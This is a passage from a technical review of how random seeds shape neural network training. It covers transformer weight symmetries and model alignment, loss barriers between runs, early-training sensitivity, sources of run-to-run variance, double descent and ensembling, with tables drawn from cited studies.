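(W_QM)(W_KM^(−ᵀ))ᵀ = W_QMM⁻¹W_Kᵀ = W_QW_Kᵀ

where M^(−ᵀ) is the inverse of M's transpose. In the same way, the value matrix W_V and output matrix W_O determine what the head moves, and only W_VW_O matters. Some designs restrict this freedom. Rotary position encoding, for example, acts between the query and key matrices, so M has to be compatible with it.

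The feed-forward layers, which process each position separately, apply a nonlinearity to each hidden unit individually, so the units can be reordered but not rotated without changing the output. Some designs also allow rescaling. In a gated feed-forward layer, for example, each unit multiplies two numbers, only one of which has gone through the nonlinearity. Multiplying the weights that produce the other number by s and dividing the unit's outgoing weights by s leaves the output unchanged.

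ViT-Base, a standard Vision Transformer that reads an image as a sequence of patches, has 12 layers, each with 12 heads of 64 dimensions. Together, the matrices inside the heads and the rotation of the residual stream give about 1.5 million independent directions in which the model's weights can move without changing any output.

Interpretability researchers can compare some parts of a transformer across runs more easily than others. The fifth coordinate of the residual stream, for example, has no counterpart in another run, because a rotation can mix it with all the others. A hidden unit in a feed-forward layer is easier to match because only its position and sometimes its scale are arbitrary. Attention heads can be compared through their query-key and value-output products once the rotation of the stream is known. Counting heads also takes care because, as Theus, Cabodi and colleagues (2025)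 point out in *Generalized Linear Mode Connectivity for Transformers*, one head can split into two that attend to the same positions and divide its output between them.

### What alignment achieves

Theus and colleagues extended weight matching to these symmetries. To align network B with network A, the procedure is:

1. Find the rotation that brings B's residual-stream weights closest to A's. A standard matrix decomposition gives the answer directly.
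2. Compare each head in A with each head in B by their query-key and value-output products, and choose the pairing with the smallest total difference.
3. Pair the feed-forward units by the similarity of their incoming and outgoing weights.

The procedure repeats these steps a few times because they depend on one another, and it needs no data. Learned matching starts from the result and refines it with the training loss. It repeatedly picks a random λ between 0.4 and 0.6, builds the interpolated network, computes its loss on a batch of examples, and adjusts the symmetry transformations by gradient descent. These adjustments don't change the outputs of either endpoint network.

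The experiments used small Vision Transformers trained from four seeds and a pair of separately trained six-layer GPT-2-style language models. Activation matching, in the table below, aligns networks by their activations instead of their weights.

| Alignment | Barrier, images (CIFAR-10) | Barrier, images (CIFAR-100) | Barrier, text (GPT-2 style) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.69 | 2.46 | 4.35 |
| Activation matching | 1.27 | 2.11 | 4.04 |
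| Weight matching | 0.36 | 0.69 | 1.57 |
| Learned matching, stream reordered but not rotated | 0.45 | 0.53 | 1.58 |
| Learned matching | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.41 |

So most of the barrier between these runs came from the choice of coordinates, and reordering alone couldn't remove all of it. The language models still have a barrier of 0.41, which corresponds to a perplexity (the exponential of the loss) about 50% above the endpoints'. Zhang and colleagues found similar results with five seeds and five text datasets, where learned matching left average barriers of 0.26 to 0.45 between AdamW runs. Adding one bend to the path reduced these barriers to between 0.04 and 0.06, but the bend is itself a trained set of weights, so this no longer tests the straight path between two runs.

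Li and Shen (2026), in *Scaling Linear Mode Connectivity and Merging to Billion Parameter Pretrained Transformers*, applied learned matching to much larger public models. They also learned the invertible matrices inside the heads and transformed both networks instead of one. The table gives their barriers before and after alignment. The last column is calculated from the perplexities they list and covers only the middle of each line, from λ = 0.1 to 0.9.

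| Pair | Stated difference in training | Before | After | After, λ from 0.1 to 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-Base | extra pretraining images | 6.57 | 0.82 | – |
| ViT-Large | not stated | 6.47 | 0.66 | – |
| Pythia-70M | duplicates removed from data | 5.90 | 0.06 | 0.45 |
| Pythia-160M | duplicates removed from data | 6.28 | 0.18 | 0.58 |
| Pythia-410M | duplicates removed from data | 4.99 | 0.37 | 0.68 |
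| Pythia-1.4B | duplicates removed from data | 5.91 | 0.19 | 0.53 |
| Pythia-6.9B | duplicates removed from data | 3.74 | 0.18 | 0.48 |
| HuggingFace 1.8B | different text collections | 7.50 | 0.55 | 0.82 |
| OLMo-7B | not stated | 8.10 | 1.53 | 1.65 |

Alignment reduced Pythia-6.9B's perplexity at the midpoint from 558 to 15.7, compared with about 13 at the endpoints. ViT-Large's accuracy near the middle of the line was about 0.1% before alignment. After alignment, it never dropped below 69% along the line, compared with 83% and 86% at the ends. Li and Shen conclude that large models are related by symmetry and connect this to the Platonic representation hypothesis.

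However, these comparisons don't isolate the seed. One Pythia model in each pair was trained on the original data and the other on a version without duplicates. One ViT-Base model had extra pretraining on a larger image collection. The 1.8-billion-weight models were trained on different text collections. A low barrier is if anything more impressive given these differences, which could also have driven the models apart, but we can't infer the effect of the seed alone from a high barrier such as OLMo's. The ten runs per size that van der Wal and colleagues assembled for Pythia would allow a cleaner test, at least up to 410 million weights.

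### Could the alignment create the connection?

Learned matching can't change what the endpoint networks compute, but it searches an enormous number of coordinate systems for one that gives the interpolated network a low loss. With over a million adjustable parameters, it might find coordinates in which the average of two quite different solutions happens to work.

In the small models that Theus and colleagues studied, learning the alignment seems to refine a correspondence that already exists rather than create one. Weight matching, which doesn't use the loss, already removes 79% of the CIFAR-10 barrier and 64% of the language-model barrier. Learning leaves the pairing of heads and units essentially unchanged and mostly makes small corrections to the rotation. Learning the alignment from scratch, without weight matching, left a barrier after 15 passes through the data, whereas with weight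 matching first the barrier vanished within one or two. The failure from scratch doesn't prove, however, that there was no alignment to find.

The same defense doesn't work for the large models, because weight matching barely lowered the barrier for ViT-Base, from 6.57 to 6.50, and raised it for Pythia-410M, from 4.99 to 5.65. Nearly all of the improvement came from learning on the task loss.

Besides aligning the models, the learned transformations also seem to have tuned their mixtures to Wikipedia text. Li and Shen trained the language-model alignments on WikiText, a collection of Wikipedia articles, and measured the barriers on held-out WikiText. After alignment, a 90–10 mix of the two Pythia-6.9B models reached a perplexity of 9.7, well below the endpoints' 13.2 and 13.0. Before alignment, the same mix scored 16.2.

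This matters for the reported barriers because the formula compares the peak of the line only with its two ends. *Linear Connectivity Reveals Generalization Strategies* (Juneja, Bansal and colleagues, 2022) uses a stricter measure, the convexity gap, which is the largest barrier on any part of the line. The last column of the table gives a lower bound on it. For Pythia-70M, the perplexity falls from about 65 at the ends to about 44 just inside them, then rises to 69 in the middle. The ordinary barrier is 0.06, but the convexity gap is at least 0.45. By this measure, none of the language models in the table comes close to a single basin.

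The averaged models also did poorly away from WikiText, so the connection so far holds mainly on the kind of text used to find it. On SciQ, a set of science questions, the Pythia-410M endpoint answered 81.5% correctly, while the averaged model scored 31.5% before alignment and 60.0% after. On PIQA, which asks for the more sensible of two ways to do an everyday task, alignment raised the averaged model's score only from 55.4% to 55.7%, compared with 66.4% for the endpoint and 50% for guessing. Li and Shen acknowledge this limitation and suggest that training the alignment further could help.

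A barrier that remains after alignment does not prove that two models differ. Li and Shen show that transforming both networks adds no freedom, because transforming only one could always achieve the same result. Yet transforming both reduced the barrier from 1.05 to 0.82 for ViT-Base and from 0.27 to 0.18 for Pythia-160M, so the one-sided search had failed to find a better alignment that was available to it. Reported barriers are therefore upper limits on the lowest barriers the symmetries allow, and there may be symmetries that nobody has included.

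One could check whether alignments are consistent. If A lines up with B and B with C, then combining the two alignments should line up A with C. Theus and colleagues cite Ito and colleagues, who argue that weight matching does better on this test than methods that learn the alignment from the loss, which may overfit to the local shape of the loss surface. One could also run learned matching on networks that are known to solve a task differently. If the barrier vanished there too, a zero barrier would be weak evidence that two networks had learned the same solution.

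### Basins that match different strategies

Juneja and colleagues studied networks suitable for such a check. These were copies of Google's language model BERT that had been fine-tuned, or trained further on a narrower task. All the models for a given task started from the same pretrained weights. The seed determined only the order of the data and the initial weights of the small output layer that fine-tuning adds.

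The main task, MNLI, is to decide whether one sentence follows from another. A model can get many examples right by answering yes whenever the two sentences share their words. This shortcut fails on a pair like "the dog scared the cat" and "the cat scared the dog". The diagnostic set HANS consists of cases that expose such shortcuts. Models with similar scores on ordinary MNLI examples can differ greatly on HANS.

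Juneja and colleagues took the five best and five worst models on the word-overlap part of HANS and measured the loss along the lines between pairs of models, using ordinary MNLI examples, where the shortcut usually works. The loss was low on lines within each group, but there was a barrier on lines between the groups. They then grouped all the models by their convexity gaps, again without using HANS, and these groups predicted HANS performance far better than the sharpness of each model's minimum did. Models in the larger basin used sentence structure, although they had their own shortcuts based on grammatical phrases. Models in the smaller basin treated a sentence more like an unordered set of words. Paraphrase and grammaticality tasks gave similar splits, though outliers were very rare in the grammaticality task.

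Different coordinates are a less likely explanation here than for separately pretrained models, because all these models started with the coordinates of the same pretrained network. Juneja and colleagues also tried to align the units within each head and found that they were already in matching order. They didn't try rotations or invertible maps, so a symmetry could still connect the basins, but there is no obvious reason a short fine-tuning run would rotate the whole residual stream.

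The match between basins and strategies isn't perfect. Models near the edge of one group behave a little like those in the other. The groups also differ in their ordinary MNLI scores, so the basins might partly reflect how well each model learned the task. Earlier work on image classifiers mostly found a single basin after fine-tuning from shared weights. Juneja and colleagues suggest that image classifiers can rely on combinations of local textures and curves, while a sentence has a single structure that has to hold throughout.

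In *Mechanistic Mode Connectivity* (2023), Lubana and colleagues studied whether connected networks also rely on the same properties of their inputs. According to Zhao and colleagues' summary, a lack of linear connectivity indicates that two models use different attributes to make their predictions. As a general rule, this can hold only after the networks are aligned, because a barrier separates the network with two swapped units from the original even though both use their input in exactly the same way.

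Zhao and colleagues used rescaling to prove that reordering isn't always enough to remove such misleading barriers. In the network w₂w₁x, for example, the weights (1, 1) and (100, 0.01) both output x. Halfway between them, the weights are 50.5 and 0.505, and the output is about 25.5x, so the squared error is about 600 when x has variance 1. A larger scale factor makes the barrier arbitrarily high. The proof covers a broad class of deep networks and holds under any reordering of the hidden units between the last two layers. But the two endpoints always compute the same function, so the result shows that barriers can mislead and gives no evidence that real runs differ. The result may also matter little in practice, because the barrier is bounded if the weights are, and Zhao and colleagues note that stochastic gradient descent may reach only a small part of the set of solutions.

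### What a zero barrier implies about mechanisms

The two-weight model shows that two runs can have zero barrier between them and still rely on different inputs. When x₁ and x₂ were identical, one run came to rely mainly on x₁ and the other on x₂, but both ended with weights that sum to 1. The weights at every point on the line between them also sum to 1, so the loss along the line and the barrier are both zero. Measuring the barrier on inputs where x₁ and x₂ differ wouldn't reveal the difference between the runs either. A linear model's squared error is convex in its weights, so no dataset can produce a positive barrier.

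A zero barrier is harder to achieve in a deep network. Each layer of the averaged network receives signals from averaged earlier layers, so the averaged network fails if the two original networks use the same units or directions for incompatible purposes. Zhou and colleagues, as described by Altıntaş and colleagues, found that the activations of connected networks can also be linearly connected, layer by layer. This gives reason to expect that a direction or head in one network has a counterpart in the other once the two are aligned. However, the networks may give that counterpart different importance, as in the two-weight model, and they may disagree on inputs unlike those used to measure the barrier.

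In the fine-tuned BERT models, the barrier on ordinary examples did separate models that behaved differently on unusual ones, which is encouraging. But networks with different strategies can also share a basin, as the two linear models do, and how often this happens is an open question. Measuring barriers alone can't answer it, because networks in the same basin are connected by definition. Finding these cases requires testing the networks on inputs where their strategies disagree, or intervening on their internal components.

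## When during training is the choice between solutions made?

Runs that share their early training can end up linearly connected, while runs with separate seeds usually don't, so something early in training seems to determine a run's basin. In the experiments on shared early training, researchers copied a partly trained network and trained the copies on differently ordered data. Each later batch pushes the copies slightly further apart, so a loss barrier between them at the end could mean that the network was in a sensitive state when it was copied, or only that the noise from data order kept accumulating.

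Kwok, Altıntaş and colleagues (2025), in *The Butterfly Effect*, removed the later noise. Their experiment has four steps:

1. Train a network up to time t.
2. Copy it, and add a small change to the weights of one copy. The change points either in a random direction or along the gradient of one extra batch.
3. Train both copies to the end with the same batches in the same order, the same random image distortions and deterministic arithmetic.
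4. Measure how far apart they end up, by weight distance, loss barrier, barrier after reordering the units, and CKA.

Without the change in step 2, the two copies end up identical, so any difference at the end must come from what training does to that change. Kwok and colleagues also ran the older version with continuing noise and, as expected, its barriers were at least as high.

### One weight is enough, at first

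The main experiments used ResNet-20, a small image classifier, on CIFAR-10. At the start of training, changing the weights by 0.01% of their initial size led to a large barrier. So did changing a single weight, even though this change was smaller than the hardware's rounding noise.

The sensitivity fell quickly. After 0.5% of training, or roughly 125 of 25,000 steps, the same changes produced much lower barriers. Halfway through, only a very large change, 10% of the size of the initial weights, still produced a barrier. Shrinking steps can't explain the early fall, because training began with a warm-up that gradually raised the step size over the first 2% of the run.

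A warm-up ten times longer made training more stable, as did a shallower, wider network with a similar number of weights. Depth and width changed together, so it is unclear which was responsible. Combining the longer warm-up with the shallower, wider network lowered the barriers further but didn't eliminate them. Adam made training less stable than stochastic gradient descent. The paper's main text and appendix contradict each other on the effects of batch size and weight decay.

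A single gradient step roughly shows why a small difference can grow. Along a direction in which the loss has curvature h, a step of size η multiplies the difference between two copies by 1 − ηh. In the two-weight model this factor was 0.6 across the valley, so differences died out. Differences grow if the curvature is negative or if ηh exceeds 2, so long warm-ups may help by keeping ηh below 2 early in training. This account also fits a result in *Nondeterminism and Instability in Neural Network Optimization*, for which Summers and Dinneen (2021) changed one initial weight by the smallest amount the computer can represent. The change altered no test predictions in a linear classifier, whose loss has no negative curvature, but adding one hidden layer was enough to make the outcome unstable. The account is incomplete, because it predicts exponential growth if the factor stays above 1 in magnitude,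 whereas Kwok and colleagues found that neither the weight distance nor the barrier grows exponentially over training.

Reordering the units of the separated copies by weight matching did not lower the barriers between them at all. Kwok and colleagues take this as a sign that the copies differ functionally, since the same procedure does lower barriers between networks with unrelated starts. But other symmetries can also separate runs from the same start, as they did in the linear networks that Altıntaş and colleagues trained with Adam, so the copies may not be different solutions.

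The CKA results help here, because neither reordering nor rotating a representation changes its CKA. Kwok and colleagues used the angle whose cosine is the CKA, so 0 means identical geometry and π/2 means none in common. Earlier and larger changes led to larger angles in the last block of layers, and larger angles went with higher barriers. Averaging the outputs of the two copies also improved accuracy more when the angle was larger. This suggests that the copies made different mistakes, whereas the angle alone could have come from merely stretching the representation.

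### Basins settle before predictions do

Results from Summers and Dinneen suggest that important parts of the outcome are still undecided after the first percent of training. They trained image classifiers identically for a number of epochs (passes through the data) and only then let the randomness vary. Even when they waited 50 epochs out of 500, the final accuracies varied almost as much as if the runs had differed from the start.

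The two findings are compatible if a run settles into its basin early but keeps moving within it. Kwok and colleagues measured barriers after one small change, while Summers and Dinneen measured accuracy under continuing noise. Two networks in the same basin can still classify individual images differently. The timing of a disturbance also affects predictions. *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets* (2023) reports that the earlier a single disturbance comes, the more the final predictions differ from those of the undisturbed run.

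The findings on the time course of the barriers, the effects of width and warm-up, and the failure of reordering all come from small image classifiers. The language models in Kwok and colleagues' study were already pretrained. In *Learned, Then Lost*, Speck and Shepard (2026) trained language models from scratch, but tested only one point in training. They took GPT-2 models with 124 million weights and replaced one of the 256 texts in the batch at step 200 of 9,536. Each altered run had an unaltered twin that was otherwise identical. At the end of training, the average barrier between a run and its twin was 0.148, compared with 4.93 between twins with different seeds. Whether the inserted text was fluent prose or random characters made no detectable difference. Despite the small barrier, the altered runs had moved 44% as far from their twins as runs with different seeds were from each other.

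On these numbers, the model's basin was largely determined 2% of the way into training. But the comparison makes that conclusion look stronger than it is, because much of a raw barrier between seeds comes from differences in coordinates. A barrier of 0.148 isn't negligible compared with the 0.41 that remained after alignment in the language models of Theus and colleagues.

Predictions in language models can remain sensitive for much longer. In *Hidden Sensitivity in LLM Pre-training*, Liu, Xie and colleagues (2026) applied a change of nominal size 0.00001 to a model with 77 million weights and replayed the same batches. When they made the change at step 2,000 of 5,000, the most likely next token differed in 35.7% of cases 200 steps later, while the validation loss hardly changed. Many of these flips occur where the model is nearly undecided, so they have little effect on the loss. A thousand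 steps after the change, the disagreement was about 27%, compared with 1 to 1.5% for a change made at step 4,000.

Liu and colleagues describe this as a pattern of sensitive windows, which fell at different times in three seeds. The learning rate may explain most of this pattern. Across ten checkpoints, how far the two copies' updates diverged correlated at 0.98 with the learning rate, but at only 0.64 with their own sensitivity score. The disagreement was also much smaller, at 2.3%, in OLMo-1B, a model with 1.5 billion weights. They didn't measure barriers, so their results don't show whether the copies had left their common basin.

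Some early differences between seeds also fade from the models' outputs. *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds* (Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel, 2025) tracked the KL divergence between models trained with different seeds. The models began with near-uniform predictions, then became sharply more alike, then sharply less alike, and then slowly more alike again. The smallest models never reached this last phase.

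### Pretrained networks

Fine-tuning image classifiers is more stable than training them from scratch, as one would expect given that it starts from weights that are no longer random. Kwok and colleagues pretrained a ResNet-50 on CIFAR-100 and fine-tuned it on CIFAR-10. When fine-tuning started from a late checkpoint, a change of 1% of the size of the initial weights left a barrier of 0.00, whereas the same architecture trained from a random start was about as unstable as ResNet-20.

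Even so, the weights of the copies moved apart, ending 39.4 units from each other after a change of 0.001% and 40.4 units after a change a thousand times larger. So training still amplified the smallest changes, but the copies stayed within one basin.

Longer pretraining didn't always make models more stable. Kwok and colleagues fine-tuned versions of BERT from checkpoints at 20,000, 200,000 and 2 million pretraining steps. On two of five language tasks, the last checkpoint gave the highest barriers. On one of these, QNLI, which asks whether a sentence contains the answer to a question, the last checkpoint also gave the best test accuracy, 91% compared with 84% for the first. OLMo-1B, fine-tuned on school mathematics problems, also became less stable with more pretraining. Kwok and colleagues speculate that a long-trained model overfits its pretraining data and becomes brittle. They averaged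 only two runs per setting, so the size of the effect is uncertain.

### Initial weights, data order and hardware

The seed doesn't control the order in which graphics processors add numbers, which can vary between runs and change the rounding. Summers and Dinneen separated this effect from those of the initial weights and the data order by training 100 CIFAR-10 image classifiers for each source of randomness, varying only that source. The networks were about 90% accurate.

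| What varied between runs | Standard deviation of accuracy (points) | Test images on which two runs disagree |
|---|---|---|
| Initial weights | 0.23 | 10.7% |
| Data order | 0.25 | 10.6% |
| Random image distortions | 0.23 | 10.7% |
| Hardware rounding | 0.22 | 10.5% |
| All four | 0.26 | 10.7% |
| One bit of one initial weight | 0.21 | 10.6% |

The standard deviation with all four sources was 0.26. It would have been about 0.47 if the sources contributed independently, because their variances would add up. Each source seems to trigger the same instability, and once that has happened, further randomness adds little. A small recurrent language model behaved similarly. On the easier task of reading handwritten digits, however, the one-bit change caused only about half as much disagreement as all the sources together, so the effect doesn't always saturate. It also takes time to develop. In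 training runs of just four epochs, *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets* finds that varying only the initial weights gives a standard deviation of 0.38 points instead of 0.45.

Fixing only one source of randomness does little to reduce disagreement between training runs. *On the Reproducibility of Neural Network Predictions* (2021) found that fixing the data order alone did not reduce disagreement, and that some remained on GPUs even with every seed fixed. Disagreement fell to zero only on CPUs with all other randomness removed.

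The evidence is thinner for larger language models. *Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025) trained five models of 300 million weights per condition. The standard deviation of the loss was 0.0076 when only the initial weights varied, 0.0072 when only the data order did, and 0.0082 when both did. This is the same pattern, but a standard deviation estimated from five runs can easily be off by a third. After fine-tuning, the particular combination of initial weights and data order may be what matters, as *Pretraining Representation Lottery Determines Fine-tuning Generalization* (2026) reports.

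The Pythia seed sweep includes variants intended to separate the effects of initial weights and data order by changing only one at a time. *Measuring Task-Agnostic Training Data Influence Across Language Model Pretraining* (2026) used them and concluded that data order may matter slightly more. But *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (2026) found a problem with the variants that have 160 million weights. Their embedding tables have padding rows for tokens that never occur. Training shrinks these rows without changing their direction, so the direction can be used to check whether two models started from the same weights. By this check, the models released as having different initial weights all started from the same weights, and they also share the same data order. If that is right, the differences between them came from something else, perhaps hardware.

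The initial weights can have a lasting effect even when the variances are similar. In *Do Deep Networks Forget Initialization?*, Das, Beneventano and colleagues (2026) multiplied all the initial weights of an image classifier by a common factor. With plain stochastic gradient descent and a small step size, test accuracy fell from 85.0% at the smallest scale to 58.6% at the largest, although every network fit at least 99.5% of its training examples. Training for 5,000 epochs instead of 300 changed almost nothing. The spread was about 4 points with Adam, and it disappeared with a standard recipe that included larger steps and weight decay. Weight decay similarly made the initial weights irrelevant in the two-weight model.

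A training recipe that erases the scale of the initial weights may still preserve their other properties. *Transformers Are Born Biased* (2026) reports that trained language models keep a statistical fingerprint of their initial weights, and that models with different initial weights have different fingerprints even when they are trained on the same data in the same order.

### How an early lead becomes permanent

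Instability explains why runs separate but not why a run reaches one solution rather than another. One possibility is that features that could serve the same function compete, and the one that is strongest at the start grows fastest.

A small extension of the two-weight model is enough to produce it. Keep the two inputs identical, but pass each through k layers, so that its contribution to the output is a product of k weights. If the weights for input i start out equal, they stay equal. Call their common value aᵢ. The contributions are then a₁^k and a₂^k, they must sum to 1, and each gradient step changes the weights by

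change in aᵢ = 2η (1 − a₁^k − a₂^k) aᵢ^(k−1)

The bracket is the remaining error, which is the same for both features. The last factor is what separates them. With one layer it equals 1, so the gap between the weights stays constant, as before. With two layers, each weight grows in proportion to its size, and the ratio stays constant. With three, growth depends on the square of the weight, so the stronger feature pulls ahead. Here is a run with k = 3, η = 0.01 and starting weights of 0.11 and 0.10:

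| Step | Contribution of feature 1 | Contribution of feature 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.0013 | 0.0010 |
| 200 | 0.007 | 0.005 |
| 300 | 0.03 | 0.015 |
| 400 | 0.3 | 0.07 |
| 600 | 0.87 | 0.13 |

Once the error reaches zero, no gradient remains to change the split, so the early lead is permanent. From the same starting weights, the final split would be 0.55 to 0.45 with two layers and 0.997 to 0.003 with four. A very uneven split also requires small initial weights. When the three-layer model starts from 0.55 and 0.50, which is also a 10% lead, it ends at 0.61 to 0.39.

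*Can Capability Enhancement be Localized?* (2026) proves a related result for attention heads in a simplified model, where a head's effect depends on four weights (query, key, value and output). When the initial weights are small and the training steps are infinitesimal, each feature gets one leading head, and the randomly drawn initial weights determine which head it is.

The experimental evidence comes mostly from modular addition. Ding, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Survival of the Fittest Representation*, found a correlation of 0.85 between a candidate feature's initial strength and how often it survived training. When they made one candidate much stronger than the rest before training, it survived nearly every time. This is better evidence than the correlation because it shows that the initial advantage itself affects survival. How the candidates compete is less certain. The researchers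 first fitted the Lotka–Volterra equations, which ecologists use to model interacting species, but the fitted equations became unstable when run forward, and a simpler linear system followed the real trajectories better.

This competition alone can't explain why altering one weight is enough to make two runs diverge. If two features in the three-layer model start with almost equal weights near 0.1, the gap between those weights grows only about 60-fold by the end of training, far too little for a rounding error to produce a different network. The instability might provide the remaining amplification by deciding near-ties between features early in training, but the experiments with altered weights did not track individual features, so they did not test this.

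## How much do runs differ in ordinary test error, and does the difference shrink with size?

A tiny change early in training can produce a different network, but the two networks may still have almost the same test error, the average error on held-out examples. In the simplest theory, the difference between runs depends mainly on the model's size relative to its training set. It is largest when the model is just big enough to fit every training example, and it shrinks as the model grows beyond that size. Evidence from trained networks is more mixed.

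### Why test error can peak and fall again

According to textbook statistics, test error follows a U-shaped curve as model size increases, because small models miss real patterns and large ones fit noise. Neural networks and many other models can instead show double descent, in which test error falls, rises to a peak near the interpolation threshold, where the model is just large enough to fit the training data exactly, and then falls again. Belkin and colleagues brought this to wide attention in 2019, although *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different* (2025) traces it back a further three decades.

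Even linear regression produces the peak. Suppose there are 100 training examples, each with P independent Gaussian features, and the answers contain random noise of variance 1. The noise then adds P/(99 − P) to the average test error when P is below 99, and 100/(P − 101) when P is above 101. This added error is about 1 with 50 features, 10 with 90, 11 with 110, 1 with 200, and 0.1 with 1,000. With exactly 100 features, only one set of weights fits all the examples, noise included, and those weights are often huge, which makes predictions on new inputs erratic. With more features, many sets of weights fit, and gradient descent from zero finds the set with the smallest norm. That solution spreads the noise over many features, so it affects each prediction less.

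Cheng and Spiegel (2026) note in *Understanding Double Descent through Universal Compression* that the peak in test error can also appear as training time or the amount of data grows, and that wrong labels make it higher. More data can therefore make a model worse near the threshold.

The theory mostly concerns the random-feature model, a network with one hidden layer whose first-layer weights stay at their random initial values. Training adjusts only the output weights, so the model is a linear regression on random features determined by the seed. If the model has more hidden units than input dimensions and the labels are noisy, test error can peak when the number of examples equals the number of input dimensions, and again when it equals the number of hidden units. The first peak occurs because the part of the hidden units' response that is linear in the input can only just fit the data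 at that point. This two-peak pattern is one form of triple descent. In a related model of trained networks, an extra peak can appear when the number of weights is comparable to the square of the number of examples. Cheng and Spiegel also cite linear models in which a suitable choice of features produces arbitrarily many descents.

### Which source of randomness causes the peak?

A prediction of the random-feature model depends on three random draws: the initial weights W, the training inputs X and the label noise ε. Averaged over all three and over test inputs, the squared error is B + V, where B is the squared error of the average prediction (the bias) and V is the variance around that average. Adlam and Pennington (2020), in *Understanding Double Descent Requires a Fine-Grained Bias-Variance Decomposition*, split the variance into seven parts:

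V = V_W + V_X + V_ε + V_WX + V_Wε + V_Xε + V_WXε

The first three are the effects of one draw alone. For example, V_W is the variance of E[ŷ | W], the prediction ŷ after averaging over inputs and noise. The others are interactions:

V_WX = Var(E[ŷ | W, X]) − V_W − V_X

This is the variance that the initial weights and the inputs explain together beyond what each explains separately. The terms for the other pairs are defined the same way, and V_WXε is the variance that remains after subtracting the other six terms.

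The interaction between seed and training sample can account for all of the variance. Suppose the prediction is a × b, where the seed sets a to +1 or −1 with equal probability and the training sample does the same for b. The prediction then averages to zero over samples for any fixed seed, and over seeds for any fixed sample. So V_W and V_X are both zero, and V_WX equals the total variance of 1.

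Two analyses from 2020 attribute the peak to different sources. In *Double Trouble in Double Descent*, d'Ascoli, Refinetti and colleagues trace it to label noise and initialization, whose contributions both become infinite at the threshold when there is no penalty on large weights, while the contribution of sampling stays finite. Adlam and Pennington attribute the peak to the interaction between sampling and initialization, because only V_WX and V_WXε become infinite. Since V_WX doesn't involve label noise, the peak exists even with perfect labels, and noise makes it worse.

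The two groups agree on the total variance but divide it differently. d'Ascoli and colleagues remove the noise first, then the initialization, then the sample, so each interaction counts toward whichever of its sources they remove first. In the a × b example, this order assigns all the variance to the seed, while the reverse order would assign it all to the sample.

| Part of the variance | At the threshold | Where d'Ascoli and colleagues count it | After averaging K seeds |
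|---|---|---|---|
| V_W | finite | initialization | divided by K |
| V_WX | infinite | initialization | divided by K |
| V_WXε | infinite | noise | divided by K |
| V_X | finite | sampling | unchanged |
| V_Xε | finite | noise | unchanged |
| V_ε and V_Wε | zero | noise | zero |

### Averaging several runs

The last column shows why both analyses imply the same remedy, an ensemble that averages the predictions of K networks trained on the same data from different seeds. Ensembling divides every part that involves W by K, and both infinite parts involve W. Averaging over fresh training sets would also work, because both parts also involve X, but fresh data is usually harder to get than another seed.

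The same parts determine how much two runs differ. If two networks share their training data but not their seed, the average squared difference between their predictions is

2(V_W + V_WX + V_Wε + V_WXε)

To take invented numbers, suppose the bias and the parts without W add up to 0.30, while the parts with W add up to 6.0 for a model near the threshold and 0.1 for a much wider one.

| Runs averaged | Test error near the threshold | Test error of the wide model |
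|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6.30 | 0.40 |
| 2 | 3.30 | 0.35 |
| 10 | 0.90 | 0.31 |
| 100 | 0.36 | 0.30 |
| no limit | 0.30 | 0.30 |

The average squared difference between the predictions of two single runs would be 12 near the threshold, but only 0.2 in the wide model. Beyond the threshold, widening a model has much the same effect as averaging more runs, because a wider model averages over more random features. d'Ascoli and colleagues find that the initialization variance eventually falls in inverse proportion to the width. With unlimited averaging, test error stays constant beyond the threshold, as in the last row. Widening also moves the threshold, though, so doubling a small model's width can put it on the peak in test error, in which case averaging two small models would do better.

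Another experiment averaged 20 five-layer networks on a simplified two-class version of CIFAR-10. With the outputs rescaled so that the weights barely moved during training, the error after averaging was roughly flat beyond the threshold, as the theory predicts. When the weights could move more, the error dipped near the threshold and then rose with width. So the theory's description of large models fails when features start to change.

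Ordinary training can require averaging over many seeds. Cheng and Spiegel trained image classifiers on CIFAR-10 with 20% of the labels replaced at random. The rise in error between two widths near the peak disappeared only when they averaged at least 32 seeds. With all the labels random, the loss still rose toward the peak after they averaged 16 seeds. Averaging models of different sizes is also less effective, because some of them are near the threshold. *Double Descent, Ensemble Emergence, and Large Model Averaging in High-Dimensional Multimodel Prediction* (2026) finds that giving them equal weight lowers the peak but doesn't remove it.

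### Is a lucky seed really better?

A seed with a higher test score may have produced a better network, or just one that happens to suit that test set. Keller Jordan tested this in *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets* by training a small ResNet 60,000 times on CIFAR-10. After 64 passes through the data, the average accuracy was 94.42%, with a standard deviation of 0.15 points and a gap of 1.4 points between the best and worst runs.

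Jordan then split the 10,000 test images into two halves. If some seeds gave better networks, the runs that did well on one half should also do well on the other. But the top quarter of runs on the first half scored only 0.02 points above average on the second. In another 60,000 runs of four passes each, scores on the two halves were strongly correlated, so real differences between seeds had mostly disappeared by the end of the longer training.

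The reason is that a fully trained network's errors on different images are almost independent. For instance, 36.2% of the runs classified one ambiguous image correctly and 60.7% another. Independence predicts that 21.97% would get both right, and 21.83% did. Each image is like a coin with its own bias, so the number of errors on a finite test set fluctuates even if all the networks are equally good. Subtracting this coin-flip variance leaves an estimate of the real differences:

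real variance ≈ variance of test error − (1/n²) × sum of qᵢ(1 − qᵢ)

n is the number of test examples, and qᵢ is the share of runs that get example i wrong. The estimated standard deviation of accuracy across runs is 0.033 points on unlimited new images of the same kind. For 1,000 networks trained on ImageNet, a much larger image collection, it is 0.034 points, compared with 0.118 points on the test set.

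Changing the seed usually does little harm to average accuracy, but it can change which mistakes a network makes. Jiang and colleagues proved in 2021 that two runs disagree exactly as often as one run errs, provided the runs are collectively calibrated. Calibration here means that, for example, of the images that 30% of runs label "cat", 30% are cats. The theorem fits Summers and Dinneen's classifiers, whose error and disagreement rates were both roughly 10%.

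Jordan's conclusion depends on stable training and on test inputs that resemble the training data. For instance, doubling the learning rate (the step size) from its best value raised the real variance about fivefold.

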